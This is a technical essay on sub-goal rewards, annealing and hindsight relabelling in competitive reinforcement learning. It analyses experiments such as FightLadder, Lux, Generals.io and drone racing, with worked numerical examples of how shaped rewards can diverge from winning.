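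An opponent can also bait the agent by making the sub-goal easier to reach. With the guard back on the direct route and b set to 0.45, the direct route earns 0.605 and the flank 0.625, so the agent correctly takes the flank. Suppose the opponent then stops defending the flag and relies on the ambush on the way home. Raiders on the direct route now reach the flag every time but still win only 20 per cent of matches. That route now earns 0.65, so an agent that is still learning will switch to it. The opponent halves its chance of losing to this agent, from 40 to 20 per cent, by letting it reach a sub-goal that only the agent's designer valued.

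The nearest experimental evidence comes from fighting games. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes a chapter on FightLadder, a set of five two-player video games in which each fighter tries to knock out the other. The chapter is based on a 2024 paper with Wenzhe Li, Seth Karten and Chi Jin. The researchers took the strongest agents from each of five multi-agent training methods in Street Fighter, froze their policies, and trained a new agent to beat each one. These exploiters won between 88 and 100 per cent of matches. Human players could also beat the original agents fairly consistently by combining a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks.

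The agents were clearly predictable, but the experiment does not show that their sub-goal rewards caused this. Showing that would require comparing them with similar agents trained only on winning, and Ding reports that the baseline algorithms could not learn to play well from that reward alone. The exploiters also practised against a fixed opponent, much like the games testers who beat DeepMind's agents on a single map.

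### The soccer robot and the racing boat

A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball vibrated next to it and never tried to score, because the rewards for touching the ball added up to more than a goal was worth (Parr, 2024, *Shaping*, lecture slides, Brown University). This well-known failure often comes up in discussions of how sub-goal rewards diverge from winning, though it is not mainly about opponents.

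The robot could have done this on an empty pitch, so we can learn little about opponents from the case. A good opponent might even have stopped the behavior by taking the ball away. But two robots with the same reward might have learned to share the ball.

*Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) avoids the vibrating robot's problem by giving the large bonus only the first time the agent reaches the ball. After that, the agent earns rewards for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal. Limiting the bonus this way removes the incentive to reach the ball repeatedly, but it would not have helped the raider in the route example, who collected the flag bonus only once per match and still took the wrong route.

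The second case is better documented. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

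The other boats in this game were mostly obstacles, and nothing in the account suggests that they made circling rewarding or tried to exploit it. A rival competing for the same targets could have reduced the points available in the lagoon, while one trying to win the race would have had reason to leave the agent there. The case therefore shows how far a score can drift from winning when opponents do not interfere, but it is not evidence of baiting or collusion.

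Accounts also differ on what kind of mistake it was. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. In OpenAI's account, the points came with the game, which the researchers had assumed reflected the goal of finishing the race. On that account, the designers used the wrong objective from the start, rather than distorting a correct one by adding a bonus. Either way, the agent looked better than a human to anyone judging it by its score.

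### Can a dense reward agree with winning?

Ding makes a more optimistic claim. A dense reward is one that pays out throughout a match, and Ding says that the one in FightLadder is chosen to coincide with win rate: if policy A beats policy B, then A also has the higher expected dense reward. Leaving out an overall scaling factor, each fighter receives

λ × (damage dealt) − (damage taken) + a bonus at the end.

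The final bonus rises with the winner's remaining health, as does the loser's penalty. The weight λ controls how aggressive the agent is.

The claim is plausible in a fighting game, where dealing damage is much more closely related to winning than touching a flag is. With λ = 1 and equal starting health, the fighter with more health at the end has dealt more damage than it has taken, so in any single round the winner gets the higher reward.

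Over many rounds, the fighter who wins more often can still average less reward. Suppose both fighters start with 100 points of health, and A wins 60 per cent of rounds with 10 points left but loses the other 40 per cent with B on 90. If the reward is damage dealt minus damage taken, A averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 90 = −30 per round and B averages +30. A bonus that grows with remaining health would widen the gap. The designer could fix this case by adding a flat reward for winning and an equal penalty for losing, each above 150 points. So the claim can fail against an opponent who loses narrowly and wins by a lot, unless the flat part of the bonus is large.

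The claim also compares two players in the same match, while a learner compares its own possible policies against the same opponent. This difference matters when λ is 3, the default in three of the five games, including Street Fighter II. Suppose a reckless style deals 90 points of damage, takes 95 and wins 45 per cent of rounds, while a careful style deals 60, takes 40 and wins 65 per cent. Before any bonus, the reckless style earns 3 × 90 − 95 = 175 and the careful one earns 3 × 60 − 40 = 140, so the learner would choose the style that wins less often. With λ = 1, they earn −5 and 20, and the learner would choose the careful style. A weight of 3 also means that both fighters can earn a positive reward by trading blows, and Ding acknowledges that a shaped reward can make the game general-sum.

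Ding presents the adjustable aggressiveness as an advantage, and it may well be one in practice. But if changing λ changes how the trained agent plays against a given opponent, not every setting can lead it to the policy that wins most often, unless several styles win equally often.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* supports this with a more general result. It calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return on one while lowering it on the other. It concludes that, when the agent can choose any stochastic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies identically, as an original reward and its potential-based version do. Other unhackable pairs exist if the agent is limited to deterministic policies or to a finite set of stochastic ones.

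Against a fixed opponent, a damage reward can track win rate across the limited range of policies a learner is likely to try. Ding's results fit this. An agent trained against the game's built-in, scripted fighters came to beat each character almost every time and completed the full game in more than 60 per cent of attempts. Reward and win rate are most likely to diverge against opponents who adapt, because they can look for exchanges in which the agent gains reward but loses the round.

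### How to detect divergence

The simplest precaution is to plot win rate and sub-goal reward as separate curves. In the route example with b = 1, an agent's total reward rises from 0.9 to 1.1 when it moves from the flank to the direct route, which looks like progress. Separate curves would show flag captures rising from 50 to 90 per cent and wins falling from 40 to 20 per cent. It also helps to record how often reaching the sub-goal leads to a win, which in this example drops from 80 per cent on the flank to about 22 per cent on the direct route.

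Win rate in self-play is of little use for detecting this divergence, since two equal copies win half their matches however badly they play. The designer needs to test against opponents that took no part in training. When Kliem and Dasgupta trained defenders against one of two attackers and tested them against the other, scores fell sharply, and shaping made little difference. Training against both attackers went better. With doubled bonuses for tagging and for avoiding the edge, one defender learned to handle both within 800,000 steps, which it failed to do without shaping. This result supports sub-goal rewards, but it doesn't show whether they help against new opponents, because the defender had trained against both attackers.

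A fixed set of test opponents can also miss weaknesses. In Ding's comparison, the highest-rated agent came from league training, which keeps a large population of agents and trains some of them specifically to beat others. A new exploiter still learned to beat the league-trained agents 94 per cent of the time. An exploiter is a demanding test because it searches for whatever the agent does predictably. It is best trained on wins where feasible, since an exploiter with the same sub-goal reward may chase the same flag and never discover the ambush.

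If an agent's win rate falls against new opponents but its sub-goal reward does not, the sub-goal bonus may be too large, or the agent may have learned too little about that kind of opponent. To find out which, the designer can train a second agent in the same way but with a smaller bonus, and run both against the same unseen opponents. If the second agent reaches the sub-goal less often and wins more, the original bonus is probably too large.

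## Annealing sub-goal rewards, or training on winning alone

If a permanent bonus is likely to mislead the agent, the designer can anneal it, which means reducing its weight during training, usually to zero. The agent then learns basic skills from the bonus and finishes training on the true objective. The bonus does not need to be potential-based, because it no longer counts at the end. But no theorem guarantees that the agent will drop the habits it formed while the bonus lasted.

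Researchers have also begun to question whether strong agents need such bonuses. In a strategy game and in drone racing, agents rewarded mostly or entirely for winning have recently beaten agents trained with shaping.

### Paying beginners to stand up

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, by Trapit Bansal and colleagues, used annealing to train a simulated four-legged "ant" and a simulated humanoid in four two-player contests. In Run to Goal, the players start face to face and race to goals on opposite sides. In You Shall Not Pass, one player runs for the goal and the other tries to block it. In Sumo, a player wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The reward is usually 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss.

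A humanoid that cannot stand will hardly ever score a penalty, so the agents also get an exploration reward at every step. In a match that ends at step T, the reward at step t is

rₜ = α · sₜ + (1 − α) · 1[t = T] · R,

where sₜ is the exploration reward, R is the competition reward, and 1[t = T] equals 1 at the last step and 0 before it. The weight α falls in a straight line to zero over 500 iterations of training, or 1,000 for Kick and Defend. Each iteration uses 409,600 steps of play. In a typical run, the exploration reward lasted for only 10 to 15 per cent of training.

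The exploration reward depends on the task. In Sumo, the humanoid gets 5 per step if its body is above a certain height and −5 otherwise. Its distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and impact are then subtracted. The kicker in Kick and Defend loses reward for being far from the ball and for the ball being far from the goal. The researchers adapted these terms from earlier work on walking and did not tune their weights.

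To test whether annealing mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the sum of the exploration and competition rewards throughout. They played the two kinds of agent against each other at intervals during training, averaging over 800 games each time. The annealed agents won clearly in both Sumo and Kick and Defend. With a permanent exploration reward, the sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre. The defender learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which an annealed defender could easily stop.

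The size of the standing reward helps to explain the sumo result. With a discount factor of 0.995, 5 points a step forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1,000, as much as an immediate win. Suppose a match lasts 500 steps, and an agent can either stand still until the match is drawn or start a fight that ends at step 200. A draw and a loss each carry a penalty of 1,000. Ignoring the smaller terms, standing still is worth about 837, while a fight is worth 1,000 if the agent wins and 266 if it loses. Fighting is the better choice only if the agent has a better than 78 per cent chance of winning. With the competition reward alone, the threshold is 39 per cent. It is below 50 per cent because the draw comes 300 steps later than the loss, so discounting cuts its penalty to about 82, compared with about 367 for the loss.

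If α starts at 1 and falls to 0 over 500 iterations, the same example gives these thresholds:

| Iteration | α | Chance of winning above which fighting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | fighting never pays |
| 200 | 0.6 | 97% |
| 250 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 375 | 0.25 | 52% |
| 500 | 0 | 39% |

Two equally good wrestlers each win half of their fights, so in self-play fighting becomes worthwhile at about iteration 390. Before then, the agents have an incentive to practise balance, which they will need in a fight.

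Even the final reward in these tasks includes bonuses for things other than winning. A successful defender in Kick and Defend gets an extra 500 for having touched the ball and another 500 for still standing. The researchers added these permanent bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

### Reward phases and longer schedules

In *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition* (2023), Chen, Tao and colleagues changed the reward in stages. They used Lux, a game from a programming competition. Two teams of workers gather fuel and build city tiles on a grid, and tiles that run out of fuel at night disappear. The team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins. One neural network controls a whole team, which can grow to hundreds of units.

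In phase 1, the team earns 0.5 for each new unit, 0.01 for each research point and 0.0001 for each unit of fuel, as well as a reward for building city tiles. Phase 2 pays only at the end of the match. The winner gets the square root of the difference in city tiles, and the loser gets the same amount as a penalty. Phase 3 pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Chen and colleagues trained agents with different combinations of phases and played them on small maps against the program that had won the 2021 competition:

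| Phases used in training | Win rate against the competition winner |
|---|---|
| 3 only | about 0% |
| 1 only | about 50% |
| 1, then 3 | about 70% |
| 1, then 2 | 85% |
| 1, then 2, then 3 | above 90% |

Agents trained with phase 3 alone learned hardly any basic skills, even though nearly every match of Lux has a winner and self-play therefore rewards one side in nearly every match. A single reward after 360 turns gives the learner very little information about which of its thousands of moves helped.

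Phase 1 taught those skills along with some bad habits. Workers built more city tiles than they could fuel, and large cities collapsed. Chen and colleagues attributed this to poor coordination, but the phase 1 rewards may have contributed, since they included a bonus for building a tile but no penalty for losing one.

The reward in phase 2 is closer to winning, but its average can still be negative for a team that wins most of its matches. A team that wins 60 per cent of its matches by 4 tiles and loses the rest by 25 averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8. Without the square root the average would be −7.6, so the root reduces the mismatch, and phase 3 removes it. However, all the win rates come from matches against one program, so they give little evidence of how the agents would do against an opponent that looked for their weaknesses.

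Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, returned to a linear schedule. Their agents, modelled on ants, bugs and spiders, learn the proportions of their own legs as well as how to fight. After about 100 rounds of training in basic movement, the agents compete for the reward

R = κ · R_dense + (1 − κ) · R_sparse, with κ = max((1,000 − t)/1,000, 0),

where t is the training round. Training in Run to Goal stops after 1,000 rounds, so κ reaches zero only as training ends, and these agents never practise for long on winning alone. Sumo training lasts 2,000 rounds, half of them without the dense reward.

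That is a much larger share of training than the 10 to 15 per cent in the 2017 experiments, but fewer steps. Huang and colleagues used 50,000 steps in each round, so κ reached zero after 50 million steps. Bansal and colleagues used about 205 million steps before α reached zero. A schedule copied from one project to another as a percentage or a number of rounds may therefore give the agent far more or less practice than the designer expects.

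Apart from speed, the warm-up also served to discourage jumping. Huang and colleagues found that without it, spiders in Run to Goal could learn to jump over their opponents. They considered this undesirable, so they rewarded the agents for moving forward close to the ground. Jumping over an opponent is a good way to win a race, though, so the early reward steered the agents away from a winning tactic. The researchers evidently also wanted a physical contest, which the reward for winning did not measure.

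### How fast to anneal

If the bonus ends too soon, the agent may lose a skill before wins begin to reinforce it. In the earlier game, a win takes ten correct choices in a row, each among four actions. Suppose a bonus has been teaching the first five. If the agent gets each of those right 90 per cent of the time when the bonus ends, and guesses the rest, it wins about once in 1,700 games. If it gets each right only half the time, it wins about once in 33,000. Until it wins, nothing rewards the half-learned skill, and random changes to the policy can erase it.

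If the bonus lasts too long, the agent keeps practising behaviour that it will later have to give up. With a schedule ten times as long, the two equal wrestlers would have no reason to fight until about iteration 3,900. By then they might stand still so consistently that they rarely tried fighting, and without trying it they could not learn that it had become worthwhile. Their estimates of how good each position is would also be out of date, because they would reflect thousands of iterations of rewards for standing.

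Opponents make both problems worse. They can exploit an agent that loses its balance when the bonus ends, and they never punish a habit they share with it.

None of these three projects compared faster and slower versions of its own schedule, so the best evidence is indirect. Bansal and colleagues gave Kick and Defend twice as long as the other tasks, and its kicker has more to learn because it must walk to the ball and then get it past a defender. The Lux results suggest that the size of the jump between phases matters too. Agents that went straight from phase 1 to phase 3 improved more slowly and ended up weaker than agents that spent time on phase 2.

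### Generals.io with and without shaping

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their territory across a grid, build armies and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the cells near its own territory. In 2025, Matej Straka and Martin Schmid trained an agent for the game using recorded expert games, potential-based shaping and self-play among several agents. The agent trained with shaping won 71.9 per cent of its games against a version trained without it, which had settled into an over-aggressive style that opponents could exploit.

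A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, dropped all three of those aids. The new agent starts from random play, trains only against its current self, and receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it played on the public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also beat the 2025 agent 22–1, losing once because of a connection failure.

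Two design choices helped the agent learn from the reward for winning. The discount factor was 1, so a win counted in full even though self-play games lasted about 730 turns. The researchers also made it easy to win early in training by starting with the generals 2 to 6 cells apart, then increasing the distance in stages until it was 17 to 28 cells. A random player hardly ever finds the enemy general on a full-size map, and they report that training there from the start did not work.

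The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60 per cent of 512 test games against a player that chose its moves at random. A designer could anneal a bonus similarly, lowering its weight when the agent passes a test instead of after a fixed number of iterations. The test opponent would have to stay the same, as it did here.

Straka and colleagues then tested what shaping would have added. They trained eight smaller agents on smaller maps, four with the plain reward and four with shaping based on the potential

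Φ = 0.3 · clip(log(a/a′)/log 1.6) + 0.3 · clip(log(l/l′)/log 1.3).

Here a and l are the player's army and land, a′ and l′ are the opponent's, and "clip" limits each fraction to between −1 and 1. A player gets the full 0.3 for army when it has 60 per cent more than its opponent, and the full 0.3 for land when it has 30 per cent more. The potential is zero at the end of the game, so the shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

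Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of D points predicts an average score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). After 24 hours of training, the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points on average, which predicts a score of about 70 per cent. After 48 hours the lead was about 90 points, which predicts 63 per cent. In direct games, the shaped agents won 75 per cent after 24 hours and 65 per cent after 48 hours. The 2025 agent's 71.9 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 163 points, so shaping helped by a similar amount in both projects.

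The results behind the average varied widely. The researchers paired each shaped agent with an unshaped one that used the same random seed. After 48 hours, two of the pairs were level, with differences of 2 and −1 points, while the shaped agents in the other two still led by 152 and 219. At the very beginning, the shaped agents were slightly behind on average. With only four pairs, it is hard to tell whether the advantage was fading in all of them or some unshaped agents had got past an obstacle that was still holding up the others.

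### Racing drones

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained small quadcopters to fly through a series of gates. They varied both the reward and the presence of an opponent, which gives four training methods:

| | Trained alone | Trained against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Dense reward** | progress towards the next gate | progress, plus a reward for gaining on the opponent |
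| **Sparse reward** | passing gates and completing laps | passing gates and completing laps, with more for doing so first |

The progress reward at each step is how much closer the drone has moved to the next gate. The sparse reward gives 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one otherwise, and 50 for completing a lap first, with penalties for crashing and for abrupt turns. This still rewards sub-goals, although the researchers describe it as a reward for winning. Each lap has six gate passes, so a drone that leads throughout earns 60 for the gates and 50 for the lap. The experiment compares a few well-spaced sub-goals with continuous guidance, and includes no drones trained on the result alone.

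There were two tracks, a figure of eight and a more complex circuit that included a diving half-loop, and each had a version with obstacles. The obstacles forced the drones to fly away from the next gate before they could reach it. When flying alone on the tracks without obstacles, drones trained with the progress reward were faster, averaging 4.76 seconds a lap on the figure of eight compared with 5.29 for those trained with the sparse reward. With obstacles, the progress-reward drones did not complete a lap on either track. A lone drone trained with the sparse reward completed 98 per cent of its runs on the figure of eight with obstacles, but none on the complex circuit with obstacles.

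Pasumarti and colleagues blame the progress reward for discouraging detours. A drone that backs away from a gate recovers the lost reward when it returns, so apart from discounting, a detour doesn't change its total progress reward. But this is hard for the drone to discover, because every first step around an obstacle is penalized. The car that had to roll backwards out of a valley had the same trouble with a potential based on distance.

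In simulation, each pair of methods raced 50 times over three laps on each version of each track. The drones trained with the sparse reward against an opponent won 91.17 per cent of their races on average. On tracks without obstacles, they beat the drones trained alone with the progress reward in all 50 races on the figure of eight and 42 of 50 on the complex circuit. Training against an opponent did not help the drones with the dense reward, which often lost more races than those trained alone with it and still failed when there were obstacles.

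The average overstates how well the winning method did in close races. In five of the twelve match-ups behind it, the opponent could not get round the obstacles reliably enough to finish three laps. On the figure of eight, the winning method's win rate fell to 62 per cent against drones trained alone with the sparse reward, and to 66 per cent against drones trained with the dense reward and an opponent. The researchers say that these opponents often flew into their drone or behaved erratically in ways that had not occurred in its training. If the average weights all twelve match-ups equally, the eight that the researchers do not single out must average about 98 per cent.

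The researchers also raced the policies on real 32-gram drones, three times for each pair of methods. On the figure of eight, drones trained with the sparse reward and an opponent did better head to head than drones trained alone with the progress reward, but the two had the same average win rate over all opponents because the sparse-reward drones drew all three races against drones trained with the dense reward and an opponent. The dense-reward drones flew badly in reality and lost to all the others, but their erratic flying led the sparse-reward drone to crash in all three races, twice when it was clearly ahead. On the complex circuit, the sparse-reward drone won two of three races against the drone trained alone with the progress reward and drew the third after a collision.

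These samples are very small, but they show how an agent can depend on competent opponents. The same sensitivity to opponents was useful in simulation on the complex circuit, where the drone averaged 5.9 metres per second against a working opponent and slowed to 5.3 once the opponent had crashed and risks were no longer necessary.

### More computing, better opponents or better rewards

Straka and colleagues suggest that shaping matters less as training gets longer. Their shaping test gives this some support, since the average lead from shaping shrank between 24 and 48 hours. Their final agent trained without shaping for seven days and became superhuman at the game. It played roughly 40 billion turns in training, about 15 times as many as each agent in the test. But they did not train a shaped agent for the full seven days, and such an agent might have been stronger or reached the same level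 sooner.

Self-play could explain these results instead. An opponent that improves along with the agent keeps wins within reach but makes them steadily harder to earn. The drone experiment is the only one here that isolates the effect of an opponent, because two of its methods share a sparse reward and differ only in whether the drone trained alone. The opponent made a large difference on the complex circuit with obstacles, where the drone trained alone never finished a run. Part of the reason may be that a drone flying alone is always in the lead, so it earns the full reward for each gate however slowly it flies, while a drone in a race has to be fast to earn it.

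Self-play was not enough in Lux, or in DeepMind's capture-the-flag experiment with a reward only at the end of the match. Self-play does not make a first win easier to find, so the Generals.io agent had to start close to its enemy. The choice of opponents also matters. In the 2017 sumo contests, humanoids trained against versions from the more recent half of their history won 63 per cent of matches against the other groups, while those trained only against the latest version won 25 per cent. Straka and colleagues used only the latest version, but they deployed an average of the agent's parameters over roughly the last thousand iterations, which they think preserves responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets.

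The remaining explanation is the quality of the reward. In Generals.io, land produces troops and troops capture more land, so the potential measures something that usually leads to a win. The drones' progress reward pointed straight through obstacles. Comparing the two games doesn't show how much this matters, because almost everything else about them differs too. Lux offers a better comparison because the game and the test opponent stayed the same when the reward changed. Switching from a reward for activity to one for the final margin raised the win rate from 50 to 85 per cent. An equivalent test for the drones would reward progress along a path around the obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues mention planning such a path, but say it would not work if the obstacles moved.

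None of the experiments varied the amount of training, the opponents and the reward in the same game. A designer who reads that an agent succeeded without shaping should therefore check what made its first wins possible. In Generals.io it was the short distance between the generals, and in drone racing it was the reward for passing each gate.

### Keeping the bonus out of the final decision

Annealing uses one policy for two purposes, first to earn the bonus and then to win. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) train a separate policy for each purpose. They call a bonus that guides learning an assistance reward. The agent trains one policy for each assistance reward, to maximise only that reward, and another to maximise only the true reward. At each step, a controller chooses which policy acts, based on the situation. The controller learns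 from the true reward alone, while each policy learns from the experience that all of them produce.

In the example of the two routes to the flag, a policy rewarded for touching the flag would take the direct route and win 20 per cent of the time. The policy trained on winning could learn what happens near the flag from those attempts, and might find the flank, which wins 40 per cent of the time. If it did, the controller would choose the flank. The size of the bonus would not affect that choice, so the designer would not have to tune the bonus or decide when to remove it. Yang and colleagues state that the method converges to the optimal policy when it uses tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action.

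Their test was a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft, in which the agents control three marines. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The assistance reward was given only for damage dealt, not for staying alive, and agents trained on it won about half the time. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards did no better. Agents trained on the true reward alone did not learn a good policy, and switching from the assistance reward to the true one midway through training could destabilise learning. Yang and colleagues' method won nearly every battle, as did an earlier method that also gives each agent two policies.

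The opposing marines followed a fixed script, so the experiment did not test opponents that learn. The theory is for agents that cooperate, and a scripted enemy is part of their environment. If the enemy adapted, the shared experience would go out of date, and the controller could learn to rely on a policy that the enemy had already learned to beat.

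## Hindsight relabelling when an opponent affects the outcome

In Yang, Meyer and de Nijs's method, a policy trained on winning also learns from battles in which another policy was seeking a bonus. Hindsight relabelling gets a similar benefit from a single policy. It stores each failed attempt a second time, with the place where the agent ended up as the goal. This second copy counts as a success, so nearly every attempt provides some reward without the designer having to invent a bonus.

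*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced the method, known as HER, with an example from hockey. A player shoots and misses the net to the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns little except that the shot failed. With HER, it also learns that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. That is correct for a player practising alone, but it may be wrong with a goalkeeper on the ice, because the keeper would have moved with the net.

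### How relabelling works

HER needs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the state and a goal as input. It also needs a rule that finds, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. If the goals are positions for a box, the rule returns the box's current position.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with a bit-flipping task. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one of them. The agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row, and it receives a reward of −1 at every step until the rows match.

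Take a row of four bits that starts at 0000, with 1111 as the target. The policy receives the state and the goal, and flips bit 1, then bit 3, then bit 3 again, then bit 2. The algorithm stores each step in a memory called the replay buffer, as a record of the state, goal, action, reward and next state. It then makes a second copy of each step, replaces the goal with the final row, 1100, and recomputes the reward:

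| Step | Action | Row afterwards | Reward for goal 1111 | Reward for goal 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | flip bit 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | flip bit 3 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | flip bit 2 | 1100 | −1 | 0 |

Finally, the algorithm updates the policy on a random sample of both kinds of copy. The update must use an off-policy method such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions chosen by any policy, because the agent chose these four actions while aiming at 1111. Q-learning can also improve on what the agent did. The row was already 1000 after the first step, and in the last step flipping bit 2 turned 1000 into 1100, so the agent can learn to skip the two middle flips.

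The network receives the goal as an input, so learning to reach 1100 also helps it reach similar targets, including some it has never reached. A standard Q-learning network solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits (8,192 possible states), and adding HER allowed it to solve rows of 50 bits (about 10¹⁵ states).

The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, to hit a puck so that it slid to a stop beyond the arm's reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. For the lifting task, half the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. Their learning algorithm solved none of the three tasks without HER, but solved all of them almost perfectly with it. HER helped even when every episode had the same goal, though training on many goals was faster.

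The best replacement goals were states that the agent reached later in the same episode, with four or eight relabelled copies of each original transition. Using more than eight made the results worse because too little of the buffer then concerned the original goals. Rewards based on the distance to the target failed on every task, with or without HER. Some agents trained on them learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced their reward.

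Unlike a bonus for touching the flag, HER gives the agent no reason to prefer a route that often reaches the flag but loses when the goal is to win. The agent gets a reward for touching the flag only in relabelled copies where that is the stated goal. It can still misjudge how likely a route is to succeed.

An agent trained with hindsight relabelling may also practise the wrong things. In capture the flag, the goal could be a location for the enemy's flag, which for a capture is the agent's own base. If the agent loses the flag halfway home, relabelling treats the attempt as a success at bringing it halfway. For a robot arm, pushing a box 20 centimetres is good preparation for pushing it 30. But if the defenders wait in ambush near the end of the route, getting halfway is easy because nobody is defending there, and it teaches the agent little about the rest.

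Researchers still use hindsight relabelling in settings without an opponent. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. When the robot fails at a task it cannot yet do, the method identifies the task it did accomplish and trains the robot on that task, so that the progress carries over to the original one.

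### Mistaking luck for skill

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that HER is an unbiased form of Q-learning if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. Unbiased means that once the value estimates are correct, HER's updates leave them unchanged on average. In a deterministic environment, an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, so relabelling changes only which goals the agent learns about and cannot distort what it learns about an action.

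When chance affects the outcome, the relabelled copies are a biased sample. Blier and Ollivier show this by adding one action to any finite task. The action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the episode.

Suppose there are 100 states, so the freeze action has a 1 per cent chance of reaching any particular goal. The agent tries it in 10,000 episodes, with the goals spread evenly over the states. Each state is the original goal in 100 episodes, and the agent reaches it in about one of them. Each state is also where the agent ends up in about 100 episodes, and relabelling each of those once adds about 100 successes. The buffer then holds about 200 attempts at each goal, of which about 101 succeeded, so the action appears to work about 50.5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. With four relabelled copies per episode, the figure rises to about 80 per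 cent.

Blier and Ollivier prove that HER overvalues the freeze action for every goal and in every state where the agent can still move. They tested this on a torus, where an agent that leaves at one edge re-enters at the opposite one. In a four-dimensional version with the freeze action, HER failed because of this bias, while goal-conditioned Q-learning without relabelling learned the task.

The torus also adds a little random noise to every move. Without the freeze action, HER coped well with this noise and learned even in six dimensions, where Q-learning without relabelling almost never hit a target and learned nothing. Blier and Ollivier's unbiased method raises the estimate for the state the agent reaches and lowers it for an independently drawn goal, so that the two changes balance when the estimates are right. This method learned with the freeze action, but it failed to teach a robot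 arm to push a box, which HER managed. HER can therefore tolerate some randomness, and its bias does most harm when one of the available actions is risky.

### A guard who sometimes makes mistakes

To the agent, a guard who errs at random is just another source of chance. Suppose the agent rushes the flag ten times. The guard stops it eight times and makes a mistake twice, so the true success rate is 20 per cent.

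HER now adds one copy of each rush, with the final state as the goal. The eight failures become successful attempts to reach the places where the guard caught the agent, and they no longer count as attempts on the flag. The two successes ended at the flag, so their copies are two more successful attempts on it. The buffer then has 12 attempts on the flag, of which 4 succeeded, and the agent estimates its chances at 33 per cent. In general, if the true rate is p and HER adds k copies of each episode, the estimate is (1 + k)p/(1 + kp):

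| Relabelled copies per episode | Successes among attempts on the flag | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| 4 | 10 of 18 | 56% |

The error can change the agent's choice because it does not raise every estimate by the same proportion, and the estimate for a certain success stays at 100 per cent. Suppose there is also a safe route that always reaches the flag but takes 12 steps longer than the rush. With a reward of 1 for reaching the flag and a discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring the discounting common to both routes, the safe route is worth 0.9¹², or 0.28, and the rush is worth 0.20. With one relabelled copy, the rush appears to be worth 0.33, so the agent chooses it and reaches the flag only a fifth of the time.

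Blier and Ollivier do not discuss opponents, so this is an inference from their result. Neither their paper nor the papers that propose the corrections described below test it with an opponent.

Whether the bias arises depends on how the opponent behaves. A guard who always does the same thing in the same situation keeps the environment deterministic, if the game itself involves no chance. The proof also requires that the agent can reach every goal. A good enough guard may make the flag unreachable, in which case the proof does not apply, but the agent also has no lucky successes to copy.

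Good opponents often have to randomise their moves, and a guard that does so makes the environment random for the carrier. At the fork in the path home, the carrier gets past half the time in equilibrium, but with one relabelled copy of each attempt it would estimate its chance at 67 per cent.

A second error arises when the opponent is also learning. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the last million steps in their buffer, and a guard can improve a great deal in that time. If half the stored rushes date from when the guard erred 50 per cent of the time and half from when it erred 10 per cent, the success rate in the buffer is 30 per cent. Relabelling raises that to 46 per cent, although the current guard errs only 10 per cent of the time.

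The overestimate applies only to luck that the agent cannot predict from the state. If the state shows whether the guard is facing the wrong way, successful and failed rushes start from different states, and the agent can learn a separate estimate for each. A designer can therefore reduce the bias by giving the agent more information about the opponent.

### Correcting the estimates

*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) proposed an early correction based on a different account of the problem. The stored actions came from a policy aiming at the original goal, and a policy aiming at the replacement goal would probably have acted differently. Lanka and Wu argue that HER therefore treats the relabelled episode as more likely than it was. They correct for this by making rewards higher in relabelled copies than in the originals. For example, if each unsuccessful step gives a reward of −1 in the original,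 it might give −0.5 in the relabelled copy.

Higher rewards for relabelled copies sped up learning for a simulated two-joint arm that reaches for a target and another that flicks a spinner into position, while lower rewards slowed it in both. The speed-up held for several kinds of reward, although plain HER sometimes caught up later.

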